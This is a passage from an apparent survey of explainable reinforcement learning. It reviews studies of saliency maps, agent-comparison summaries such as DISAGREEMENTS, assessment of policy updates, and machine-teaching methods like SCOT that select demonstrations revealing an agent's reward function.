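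In the first task, participants described each agent's strategy in writing and chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to it, such as power pellets, ghosts or Pac-Man. They gained a point for each object connected to the agent's goal or to its main source of information, and lost up to a point for each wrong one. In the second task, as in Amir and Amir's experiments, they chose which of two agents should play for them. Huber and colleagues excluded five people from the analysis of the first task and 11 from the second because they hadn't watched enough of the videos.

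| Average result | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for choosing objects, all three agents | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices between agents | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction in the first task, out of 5 | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

The selection of states affected the results more than the saliency maps did. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips led to significantly better object choices than random clips, both with and without maps. They also helped people choose between agents, although this effect was significant only without maps. People who saw random clips without maps did little better at this than the 50% expected from guessing.

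Adding maps produced no statistically significant improvement, though two results came close. With maps, correct choices between agents rose from 54% to 65% when people saw random clips (p = 0.062), and the score for written descriptions rose from 1.50 to 2.13 when people saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (p = 0.088). Huber and colleagues had expected maps to matter more than the selection of states in the first task, but they rejected that hypothesis.

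Adding maps to random clips may even have done harm, since the score for choosing objects fell by half. The statistical tests were one-sided, checking only for improvement, and the reported p-value of 0.965 implies about 0.04 for a test in the opposite direction. Nobody had predicted a drop, so this result is only a reason to check for one in future studies.

Participants wrote better descriptions mainly because they noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. This observation earned a point for every agent, so participants could get the point just by describing where the green patch was. The maps did not help people work out how the agents' goals differed, but HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did.

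Many participants seem to have ignored the maps. Fewer than a third of the justifications in the first task mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer did in the second. In pilot studies, some people misread the highlighting and thought an agent was good because its map was spread over many areas, when it had not yet learned what was important. Participants with training in AI did better at choosing between agents when they had maps, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

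Huber and colleagues suggest showing the maps only when a user asks for them, and adding text that explains how to read them. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaced the maps with a breakdown of the rewards the agent expects.

### Stories that go beyond the map

Even someone who reads a saliency map correctly can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found saliency maps used to support 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as one paper's claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

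Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations by changing the game and computing new maps. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and good agents often dig a tunnel through the wall. The maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the maps should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere in the wall. But when they moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original highlighting.

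The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using it to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the salience of the score hardly changed. Enemies also seemed to become more salient as they came closer, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no meaningful relationship between distance and salience, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their salience.

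These results count more clearly against the explanations than against the maps. The Breakout agent may have learned to respond to a tunnel in only one place, in which case the maps were right and the general explanation about tunnels was wrong. In Amidar, the maps correctly indicated that the score mattered, since tampering with it changed how well the agent played, but they could not show how the agent used it. People only thought they saw a link between salience and distance.

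### Whether the map reflects what the agent learned

A separate test checks the maps themselves by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and computing a new map after each step. A map that stays the same cannot reflect what the network learned. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) reports that some methods failed when researchers ran this test on image classifiers.

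The LRP maps in the Pac-Man study only partly passed a test in which Huber and colleagues randomised the network. The maps changed as the network was randomised, but they depended too little on its last layers, which turn the detected patterns into a Q-value for each action. They therefore didn't distinguish well between actions. They could show that the area around Pac-Man mattered but not why he went left instead of right, which may be another reason they helped so little.

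Huber, Limmer and André tested five saliency methods that perturb the input, using 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. Most depended on the learned weights, but the method of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the output layer because its formula adds up changes across all actions. When Huber and colleagues measured changes for only the chosen action, the dependence increased greatly.

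They also tested whether the highlighted pixels influence the agent. They covered the whole screen, uncovered it 84 pixels at a time in the map's order of importance, and recorded how quickly the agent's output recovered. For the Pac-Man agent's Q-values, Occlusion Sensitivity, which covers regions in black, scored 3.08 when the test also used black, compared with 0.53 for a random order. When the test covered the screen with random noise instead, Occlusion Sensitivity scored 0.54 and the random order scored higher, at 0.85. Computing the maps with grey patches raised the score on the noise test to 2.98 but lowered the score on the black test to about that of a random order.

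Which parts of the screen drove the choice therefore depends on what replaces the hidden part and on whether one asks about the value of the situation or the preference for one move. With suitable settings, Occlusion Sensitivity gave the best results for value and SARFA for move preference.

### Using maps to suggest hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps, but as a way to find hypotheses. Their template for a hypothesis is: certain objects are salient, therefore the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For Breakout, one such hypothesis is that the bricks are salient, therefore the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in its steering the ball there. An experimenter can test this by moving the tunnel. People watching a finished summary usually have no simulator to run such a test, so this use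 of saliency maps suits developers better.

In one example from Greydanus and colleagues, several partly trained Pac-Man agents kept running into ghosts, and saliency maps showed that the ghosts had little influence on the agents' moves. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agents received zero instead of a penalty when a ghost caught them. The Pong agent's supposed reliance on a fixed series of movements is a similar hypothesis, and one could test it by changing how the opponent plays.

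Maps can also reveal that an agent relies on a cue when this isn't apparent from its behaviour. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on screens with extra pixels that gave away an expert's next move. The researchers could not tell these agents from normal ones by watching them play, but the maps highlighted the extra pixels. The researchers showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the normal agent rose from 35.5% after the plain videos to 58.1% after the same videos with maps. Since everyone saw the plain videos first, some of the improvement may have come from a second viewing.

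*xSRL* (2024) tested local and global explanations separately and together, though not specifically saliency maps. In the study, 270 people answered questions about agents in a navigation task. For unsafe agents, average accuracy was 48% with local explanations and 60% with either global or combined ones. For safe agents, it was 69% with local explanations, 74% with global ones and 77% with both. As in the Pac-Man study, the global explanations contributed more than the local ones. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses LRP maps to measure systematically what agents respond to.

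*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) lets the agent choose what to highlight based on what would help an observer infer its policy. In a first test in simulated tunnels, the agent mostly highlighted obstacles and the cells that gave it rewards. It left out cells of other colours because highlighting them would have led the observer to infer a different policy. The observer was a computer model, so we still don't know how people would read such maps. Choosing highlights this way also changes what a map means, since the parts that best convey a policy may not be the parts that most influenced a particular move.

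## Summaries that compare two agents or two versions of one agent

Suppose two Pac-Man agents are equally good at escaping ghosts, but one clears the maze section by section while the other leaves stray pellets behind and has to go back for them. HIGHLIGHTS selects the states with the largest gaps between Q-values, so it will probably show both agents escaping ghosts. The two summaries will look much the same, so a person choosing between the agents will not learn how they differ.

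Amitai and Amir (2021) argue in *I Don't Think So* that agents are hard to compare through their summaries because existing methods summarize each agent independently. Good agents are likely to find the same states important and act the same way in them, so their summaries may look alike. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer still can't see what one agent would have done in the other's place. Few researchers have worked on this problem, and Saulières lists only two works on policy summaries under policy comparison.

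### The DISAGREEMENTS method

Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for states in which two agents choose different actions, π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s). Large tasks have too many states to check every one, so one agent, the Leader, plays the game while the algorithm queries the other, the Disagree-er. Both agents always choose the action with the highest Q-value.

1. In each state, the algorithm looks up both agents' choices. If they match, the Leader makes the move and the game continues.
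2. If they differ, the algorithm saves the state and lets the Disagree-er play on from there for h steps, recording the states it reaches.
3. The algorithm then restores the saved state, and the Leader makes its own move and plays on until the next disagreement.
4. After a set number of games, the algorithm pairs each of the Disagree-er's branches with the Leader's steps from the same state and scores how far apart the two outcomes are.
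5. It keeps the k highest-scoring pairs, subject to rules that keep them diverse. No two clips may start or end in the same state or share more than a few states. The algorithm also rejects a pair if both agents are in the same state one step before the end.

One possible score adds up how strongly each agent prefers its own move to the other's. Suppose the Leader's Q-values are 600 for right and 400 for left, and the Disagree-er's are 300 and 700. Dividing each Q-value by the agent's total gives the Leader a preference of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for right and the Disagree-er a preference of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for left. The disagreement therefore scores 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. But a disagreement with a high score may hardly matter, because the agents might go around opposite sides of a block and reach the same place a few steps later.

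Amitai and Amir therefore used a score based on where each agent ends up:

Im = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|, where V(s) = V^L(s) + V^D(s).

Here s_L and s_D are the last states of the Leader's and the Disagree-er's branches, and V^L(s) and V^D(s) are the two agents' highest Q-values in state s. Agents with different reward functions may have Q-values on very different scales, so the algorithm first divides each agent's Q-values by that agent's largest absolute Q-value across all states.

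The following table applies the score to three invented disagreements. In each sum, the Leader's value comes first.

| Disagreement | Value of the Leader's end state | Value of the Disagree-er's end state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power pellet or regular pellets | 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Left or right around an empty block | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 | 0 |
| Hunt ghosts or clear pellets | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | 0 |

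The score works as intended for the first two disagreements. In the first, both agents assign a higher value to the Leader's end state, and in the second, the routes meet again. In the third, each agent assigns a much higher value to its own end state, but the two differences cancel out when added. The score therefore favours disagreements in which both agents assign a higher value to the same end state. This suits a person looking for the more skilled agent, but not a person choosing between two competent agents with different aims.

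### Experiments with Frogger and highway driving

Amitai and Amir trained three competent Frogger agents. The expert averaged 110,000 points, an agent with half as much training averaged 50,000, and an agent that was worse at seeing approaching cars averaged 55,000. They recruited 74 people online and randomly assigned each to one kind of summary. Each participant chose the better agent in all three pairs and earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer.

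One group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS video for each agent. The other group saw two slowed-down DISAGREEMENTS videos for each pair of agents, with both agents on screen at once. Each agent was the Leader in one of the two videos, since the algorithm only finds disagreements in states the Leader reaches. Every video had five clips of ten states.

People did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS on all three pairs. The effect sizes (rank-biserial correlations) were 0.49 for both pairs that included the expert and 0.24 for the two weaker agents. For a right-or-wrong answer, this correlation equals the difference between the two groups' success rates, so the gains were about 49 and 24 percentage points. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS videos often described the expert as indecisive. Amitai and Amir suspect this impression came from a single clip in which the frog hopped back and forth between logs.

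The two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the summaries. Among people who chose correctly, confidence was also similar.

The improvement may not come entirely from the choice of states. The DISAGREEMENTS group saw ten clips of each agent instead of five, and saw both agents start from the same situation. A fairer test of the selection rule would also show both agents side by side in random states.

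In a second experiment, 45 people watched cars with different reward functions on a simulated highway. They judged which of two cars showed a trait more strongly, such as keeping its distance from other vehicles. DISAGREEMENTS led to significantly better answers for only one of the two pairs of cars, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, the DISAGREEMENTS clips happened to show one car in an empty lane, so it drove fast and seemed careless about distance. The evidence that DISAGREEMENTS helps people recognise different aims is much weaker than the evidence that it helps them recognise different levels of skill.

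### Separating preference from ability

Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted the method to find differences in aims. They collect disagreements in the same way but keep only those that meet three conditions:

- Both agents are confident in their choices. The algorithm converts each agent's Q-values into positive weights that add up to 1 (a softmax), and the average of the two highest weights must exceed a threshold of at least 0.8.
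- The agents assign similar values to the state where they disagree, differing by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- After k steps, each agent is about as satisfied with its own end state as the other is with its own, again within 0.1.

The disagreement over whether to hunt ghosts or clear pellets, which scored 0 above, passes the third test because each agent values its own end state at 0.9. If one agent valued its end state much lower than the other did, Gajcin and colleagues would attribute the disagreement to a difference in ability.

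They then compare the features of the two agents' end states, such as speed or distance from another car, and describe the statistically significant differences in a sentence. They applied this to two simulated cars merging into an occupied lane, one trained to favour safety and the other to favour speed.

These tests rely on each agent's estimates of its own results, so a poor driver that overestimates its results could pass as a competent driver with unusual preferences. The confidence test also depends on the scale of the Q-values. If two actions have Q-values of 600 and 605, the softmax gives the better one a weight of 0.99, although the choice barely matters.

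### Describing an update as a list of changes

Someone who already knows an agent may only need to learn what an update changed. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2022) describes a new policy as a list of changes to the current one. In the paper's example, a fitness app might tell a user who mostly does cardio that lifting weights instead of stretching afterwards will improve fat loss.

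Their algorithm looks for states where the two policies' most likely actions differ and lead to different next states. It also counts large differences in the probabilities of these actions and next states. From each such state, it follows both policies and branches again if they diverge later. The number of branches grows exponentially, so the user sets a limit. A classifier then groups the states into regions that a few rules can describe. Yao and colleagues also limit how much the new policy may depart from the old one, so that the list stays short.

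A shorter description may still take more effort to use. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) asked people to use a decision tree to predict an agent's moves in a maze. Some trees gave the agent's action in every case. In others, the action was sometimes given only as the same as that of "Alice", whose rule participants had memorised: go up in one half of the maze, down in the other, and stay put if blocked.

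Ninety-eight per cent of participants answered a test question about Alice's rule correctly. Even so, when the complete tree was no larger than the one that referred to Alice, people generally answered faster or found the task easier with the complete tree. When the tree that referred to Alice was smaller, there was no significant difference. Recalling a second policy seems to have cancelled out the benefit of the shorter description, and a real agent's previous policy would be much harder to remember than Alice's rule. Comparison may therefore help people choose between agents without making either one easier to predict.

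### Judging whether feedback improved an agent

An agent may learn the wrong lesson from a few corrections, or improve in one situation and get worse in others. The people who corrected it may still assume that the new version is better. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people can tell if it is.

In a study by Solomon and colleagues, participants trained an agent to collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for each step. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent on one board and corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then chose, from a set of previously trained policies, the one that best matched all their corrections so far. The researchers told participants that an update could make the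 agent better or worse, and showed them the change in one of four ways.

| Condition | What participants saw after an update | People |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A notice that the agent had changed | 69 |
| Same context | Old and new versions on the board where they gave feedback | 62 |
| Random context | Both versions on a randomly chosen board | 76 |
| Salient contrast | Both versions on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

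Participants then decided whether to accept the update, except in the control group, which received every update automatically. The control group's results therefore reflect only how often the updates helped, without any human judgment. The new version did better on the feedback board 74% of the time, but its average across 18 boards was better only 65% of the time.

The salient-contrast group was more accurate than the other three groups at choosing the version that was better across all 18 boards, and the differences were statistically significant. The advantage came mainly from harmful updates. When the new version was worse, 72.7% of the salient-contrast group's choices were correct, compared with 42.0% in the same-context group, which accepted most of the harmful updates. On the feedback board itself, however, the same-context group was more accurate than the salient-contrast group.

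Solomon and colleagues attribute the mistakes to a tendency to assume that feedback helps. They cite earlier research in which people trusted automated systems too much and kept trusting them after updates made them worse. The same-context results also have a simpler explanation. More updates helped on the feedback board than helped overall, so some participants must have seen a real improvement on that board and reasonably concluded that the agent was better in general.

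The study also addresses the question that the Frogger experiment left open. The random-context group also saw both versions side by side but made significantly worse choices than the salient-contrast group, so the selection of situations matters in addition to the side-by-side display.

At the end, participants chose whether to play a round for a bonus themselves or let the agent play it. The salient-contrast group chose the agent most often, but the difference was significant only against the random-context group. Within the salient-contrast group, people who let the agent play had better agents than people who played themselves, which is a better sign of well-placed trust than how often the group chose the agent. The other groups showed no such difference. Average satisfaction with the explanations was similar in all three groups that saw demonstrations, and the same-context group gave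 the highest ratings for seeing how their feedback had changed the agent.

The system used the task's exact scoring rule to find the most revealing board. A developer with such a rule could simply calculate which version is better. When people's preferences are known less precisely, the system would have to estimate which situation is most revealing, and the estimate could be wrong.

The board with the largest difference can also be unrepresentative. If an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 10 on the only other board, it is better by 7 points in total, but the demonstration would show only the loss.

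### Flaws that both agents share

DISAGREEMENTS never branches where both agents choose the same action, even if that action is a serious mistake. Suppose neither of two Pac-Man agents has learned to account for ghosts around corners. If both turn right at a junction and die, the algorithm records no disagreement, no matter how many games it runs. The fatal turn can appear in the summary only if it happens just before or after a disagreement. Similarly, if two versions of an agent lose the same number of points in the lava on a board, their score difference is zero, so the salient-contrast method will not choose that board over one where their scores differ.

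Shared flaws are especially likely when an update changes an agent only slightly, because the new version keeps most of the old one's behaviour. Separately trained agents can also share flaws if they learned in the same simulator or from the same faulty reward function. A comparison can therefore help a person choose the better of two agents even when neither is safe.

Gajcin and colleagues suggest that developers could debug an agent by comparing it with a known expert. If the expert avoids the ghost around the corner, the two agents disagree at the fatal turn. The scoring rule may still rank this disagreement low if the branches end before the ghost catches the flawed agent. The flawed agent's value estimates don't reflect the danger at that point, so only the expert's estimates would show that the flawed agent's branch ends in a worse state.

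## Choosing demonstrations that teach the agent's objective

On an empty highway, a cautious self-driving car and an aggressive one both keep to their lane at the speed limit. If they have to merge and another car is in the way, the cautious one may brake and merge behind it, while the aggressive one speeds up and cuts in. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) use this contrast to argue that people should see the behaviour that best reveals a robot's objective. The methods described so far choose clips by the agent's Q-values, by how often situations occur or by how two agents differ, without estimating what a viewer would conclude from the clips.

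*Machine teaching* starts from that estimate. In machine learning, a learner gets examples and has to find a model that fits them. In machine teaching, a teacher already knows the model and looks for the cheapest set of examples from which a particular learner will arrive at it. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem as

minimize TeachingCost(D), subject to TeachingRisk(θ̂) ≤ ε, where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D).

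Here D is the set of examples, θ̂ is what the learner infers from them, and ε is how far θ̂ may fall short of the target. The cost is often the number of examples. In a policy summary, the learner is the viewer, the examples are demonstrations of the agent's behaviour, and the target is usually the agent's reward function. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. A viewer who has learned the reward function and can plan with it should be able to predict what the agent will do even in situations the summary left out.

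### What a detour around mud reveals

A delivery robot loses 1 point for every step and an extra c points for entering mud. The viewer knows this but does not know c, which is 3. The example follows one in Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*. Consider three demonstrations:

- A patch of mud lies on the direct route, and going around it takes two extra steps. The robot goes around, so c is above 2.
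- On another board, going around takes four extra steps. The robot walks through the mud, so c is below 4.
- On a dry board, the robot takes the shortest route. This reveals nothing about c.

Strictly, c could also be exactly 2 or exactly 4, since the robot might have chosen between two equally good routes.

The same reasoning works for any reward function that is a weighted sum of features, R = w·φ. The features φ might be "took a step" and "entered mud", and the weights w are the points for each. Let μ(s, a) be the total of each feature, discounted for delay, that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The Q-value is then w·μ(s, a). If the agent always acts optimally and takes a when it could have taken b, then a's Q-value must be at least as high, so

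w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

In the mud example, w is (−1, −c). Without discounting, the two-step detour adds two steps to the direct route and avoids one patch of mud, a difference of (2, −1). The inequality becomes −2 + c ≥ 0, or c ≥ 2. Refusing the four-step detour gives a difference of (−4, 1), so c ≤ 4.

Each possible set of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Each inequality rules out the half of this space on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. A long demonstration can produce many inequalities, because the agent passes up alternatives at every step. The dry walk rules out only the half in which steps earn points, which the viewer had already excluded.

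### Rewards that demonstrations cannot tell apart

On a grid where the robot moves up, down, left or right, any two routes between the same squares differ by an even number of steps. If no board has more than one patch of mud, a robot with c = 2.5 therefore behaves exactly like one with c = 3.5, and no demonstration can separate them. Brown and Niekum use the term *behavioural equivalence class* for the set of all weights under which a policy π is optimal:

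BEC(π) = {w : π is optimal for R = w·φ}.

A set of demonstrations also has a class, which consists of the reward weights under which every demonstrated action is optimal. This class always contains the policy's class and is usually larger. When the two are equal, further demonstrations give no more information about the weights.

Some ambiguity remains in every task. Doubling all the weights changes none of the agent's choices, and a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every action equally good. Lee and colleagues avoid both problems by fixing the length of the weight vector at 1. Brown and Niekum exclude constant rewards and do not require the learner to find the true weights, only weights that lead to a policy that earns, under the true reward, as much or nearly as much as the agent's own policy.

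That standard applies only to the environments used for teaching. Suppose a new board has three patches of mud in a row, and avoiding them takes eight extra steps. Crossing costs the robot 9 points, so it takes the detour. A viewer who had settled on c = 2.5 would expect it to cross, at a cost of 7.5, despite having predicted every earlier board correctly. Adding the new board to the pool of possible demonstrations would fix this error, but the designer would have to think of it. An agent can also learn an unintended goal because of the same ambiguity, even when its training looked successful.

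### Finding the smallest teaching set

Testing every combination of demonstrations would take far too long. Brown and Niekum turn the search into a set-cover problem, in which the aim is to cover a list of items with as few sets as possible. The items are the inequalities that define the policy's equivalence class, and each demonstration is a set that covers some of them. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), has five steps:

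1. Compute the optimal policy and its expected feature totals.
2. List the inequalities for the whole policy.
3. Remove the redundant ones. For example, c ≥ 1 adds nothing to c ≥ 2.
4. Generate demonstrations from every starting state and record which inequalities each one covers.
5. Add the demonstration that covers the most uncovered inequalities, and repeat until none are left.

To see how this works, add charging stations to the delivery task. Using one is worth r points, and the true value is 3.5. Suppose the policy's class comes down to four inequalities, c ≥ 2, c ≤ 4, r ≥ 2 and r ≤ 4, and these demonstrations are available:

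| What the robot does | Inequalities covered |
|---|---|
| Walks across dry ground | None |
| Takes a two-step detour around mud | c ≥ 2 |
| Takes a two-step detour to a charger, then crosses mud instead of taking a four-step detour | r ≥ 2, c ≤ 4 |
| Takes a two-step detour around mud and ignores a charger four steps out of its way | c ≥ 2, r ≤ 4 |

SCOT picks the last two demonstrations, one at a time, and stops because together they convey everything that behaviour can reveal about the two weights.

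Picking the best demonstration one at a time does not always produce the smallest set. But by a standard result on greedy methods, demonstrations picked this way cover at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many inequalities as the best possible set of the same size.

An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes picks demonstrations that shrink the volume of the remaining weight space. Brown and Niekum found that it tends to stop too soon. If the demonstrations include two equally good actions in the same state, the inequalities force their values to be equal. The remaining weights then lie on a flat slice of the space, which has zero volume even though it can contain many different weights. Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grids with eight features. SCOT chose 17 state-action pairs on average, and a simulated learner that studied them was wrong in 0.7% of states. The most thorough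 version of the volume method chose about eight pairs, left the learner wrong in 19% of states, and took nearly three hours, compared with one second for SCOT.

Brown and Niekum also built a learner that assumes its teacher chose the examples well. Given SCOT's demonstrations of a ball-sorting task, it learned more efficiently than a learner that treated them as ordinary behaviour. People who know they are watching a summary may reason the same way. If they see the robot avoid mud and never see it cross any, they may conclude that it always avoids mud, because otherwise the summary would have included a crossing. That inference is sound if the summary is complete, but wrong if the designer ran out of room to show a crossing.

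*Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2021) notes that these methods assume the teacher knows both the reward function and how the learner learns. A developer who knows the weights could just tell people what they are. The inequalities also assume that the agent behaves optimally. If the robot mistakenly crosses mud that it could have avoided in two steps, the viewer will wrongly infer that c is at most 2, which contradicts what the robot showed elsewhere.

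### Viewers who draw approximate conclusions

SCOT's ideal viewer notices every alternative the agent passed up and compares the totals without error. Huang and colleagues doubted that people could do this, and described viewers by how their beliefs change. A viewer starts with a probability P(θ) for each possible set of reward weights θ and updates it after every demonstration ξ:

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξ_n) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξ_n | θ).

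The teacher selects up to ten environments, one at a time, looking for those in which the agent's behaviour will give the true weights the highest final probability.

The choice of demonstrations depends on P(ξ | θ), how plausible the viewer would find the behaviour ξ if the weights were θ. For an exact learner, it is 1 if the behaviour is optimal under θ and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues relaxed this in two ways. In the deterministic version, the viewer rules out θ only if the behaviour is further than some threshold from the optimal behaviour under θ. In the probabilistic version, the viewer never rules out any θ, and plausibility falls with distance d as e^(−λd).

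Suppose a viewer thinks that c is 1, 3 or 5, each with probability one third. An exact learner rules out 1 after the two-step detour and 5 after the robot refuses the four-step detour, leaving only 3. A probabilistic learner with λ = 1 that measures distance in lost points instead reduces the weight of each unlikely value. If c were 1, the detour would have wasted one point, so the learner multiplies the weight of c = 1 by e^(−1), or about 0.37. The refusal reduces the weight of c = 5 by the same factor. After both demonstrations, this learner gives c = 3 a probability of only 58%. A second pair of similar demonstrations raises it to 79%. Probabilistic learners therefore benefit from examples that would be redundant for an exact learner.

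Huang and colleagues tried three measures of distance. The first is the reward lost, as in this example. The second is the physical distance between the two paths, for viewers who cannot tell similar-looking paths apart. The third treats paths as identical if they follow the same strategy, such as merging in front. Each measure has a deterministic and a probabilistic version, but the two versions give the same result for the strategy measure, so there were five approximate models.

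### The driving study

Huang and colleagues tested these models with a simulated car on a three-lane highway with one other vehicle, and had 21,216 traffic situations to choose from. The car's reward function had five features, including its distance from the other vehicle, its acceleration and its progress towards its goal. The car had to choose between two strategies in three kinds of situation. It could merge in front of the other vehicle or behind it, follow a slower car or overtake it, and speed up or change lanes when a car was close behind.

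They recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched examples selected using one of the six models (one exact, five approximate). Then, for each of six new situations, they chose which of four paths best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong.

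The exact model selected a single example, in which every other set of weights would produce a path at least slightly different from the car's. An exact learner would need no other examples. People who saw this example scored significantly lower than people who saw the examples from the best approximate model, which used physical distance and a threshold (p = 0.025). The number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03), so it does not explain this difference. Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. Huang and colleagues had picked the best of five models using the same data, and a simple correction for this would raise the p-value to 0.125, so the result is suggestive but needs repeating.

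A follow-up with 28 people used eight randomly chosen situations as examples. The best model's examples worked better, but not significantly (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues also found that people did well on a strategy if they had seen an example of it. Those who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than those who had seen neither. For example, people who had only seen the car merge in front expected it to do so every time.

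Huang and colleagues therefore made the algorithm add examples until it had shown every strategy, and tested two new conditions with 53 people. The best model's examples, with these additions, beat randomly chosen situations (p = 0.049, uncorrected, as they acknowledge). Randomly choosing one example of each strategy did not (p = 0.159). Showing both sides of a choice seems to help, but the study provides only weak evidence that modelling the viewer adds much.

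The mistake people made is also hard to explain if they were inferring rewards, because a viewer who weighs safety against speed should realize that a car that merges in front when there is room might drop back when there isn't. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly learn the policy directly, or may first guess the strategy and then the details.

### Whether people infer rewards or copy actions

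Imitation learning means learning a policy directly from examples, without inferring a reward function. To predict the robot's next move, an imitator looks for the most similar situation in the summary and expects the same action. A summary for imitators should therefore contain typical situations from across the task, whereas one for reward inference should contain trade-offs that reveal the reward function.

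*Toward Robust Policy Summarization* found in simulations that each kind of learner did best with a summary built for it, and that the harm from a mismatch depended on details such as clip length. In Pac-Man, summaries built for reward inference helped imitators most when each clip was two steps long. In the HIV treatment task, imitators did better with clips of two or three steps than with clips of four. Shorter clips probably covered more of the task, since the total number of states was fixed.

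Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) followed this up with a study of 147 people in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. In the HIV task, participants saw bar graphs of six blood measurements and predicted which of four treatments the agent would choose. The disease and the drugs were disguised. In the other task, an agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles, and each colour was worth a fixed number of points that participants did not know. Each person saw one summary, built either for imitation or for reward inference (using SCOT), and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table compares their accuracy with that of simulated learners on the same states.

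| Task | Summary built for | Simulated imitator | Simulated reward inferrer | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Imitation | 67% | 33% | 45% | 25% |
| HIV treatment | Reward inference | 33% | 78% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | Imitation | 78% | 22% | 38% | 20% |
| Coloured grid | Reward inference | 11% | 100% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV task, people did significantly better with the summary for imitators. When Lage and colleagues asked participants how they had made their predictions, 78% described some form of imitation, such as looking for the most similar graph. Only one person described inferring a goal. This makes sense because people who don't know how a drug changes the blood measurements can't plan a treatment, even if they know what the treatment is meant to achieve.

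On the coloured grid, the type of summary made no difference. 27% of participants described inferring rewards, for instance by noticing that the agent seemed to head for blue squares, and 15% described imitation. The other answers were too vague to classify. People who described inferring rewards were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. Reward inference may have been the better method for this task, or more able or careful participants may have been more likely to use it.

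Both simulated learners used features that people did not always use, and no choice of demonstrations can teach people the correct weights for features they are not considering. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the middle of the screen, although the instructions said that only colour mattered. In the HIV task, some matched the overall shape of the graphs and others compared the heights of individual bars.

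Lage and colleagues used only one summary of each type per task, and they chose the summaries and test states to produce a large gap between the simulated learners, so the results may not carry over to other summaries of the same agents. SCOT also assumes exact inference, so they did not test whether a summary for approximate reward inference, like those in the driving study, would have suited people better.

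### Ordering and simplifying the examples

SCOT's demonstrations each convey as much information as possible, which may make them hard to follow. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) tried to make them easier to learn from by using techniques from human teaching. They measured how informative a demonstration is by the size of its equivalence class. If the class is small, few sets of weights fit the demonstration, so an ideal learner gains a lot from it, but Lee and colleagues expected people to find it harder to interpret.

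Their method starts with SCOT's demonstrations and fills the remaining places with easier ones. It sorts the candidates (25,600 in the delivery task) by the size of their class, divides them into groups and draws from every other group, so that consecutive examples differ clearly in difficulty. The viewer sees them from easiest to hardest, a technique known as scaffolding. Among similarly informative candidates, the method prefers boards that closely resemble the one before. If the only change is a new patch of mud and the robot now takes a detour, the mud is the obvious cause. The method also prefers boards without irrelevant mud.

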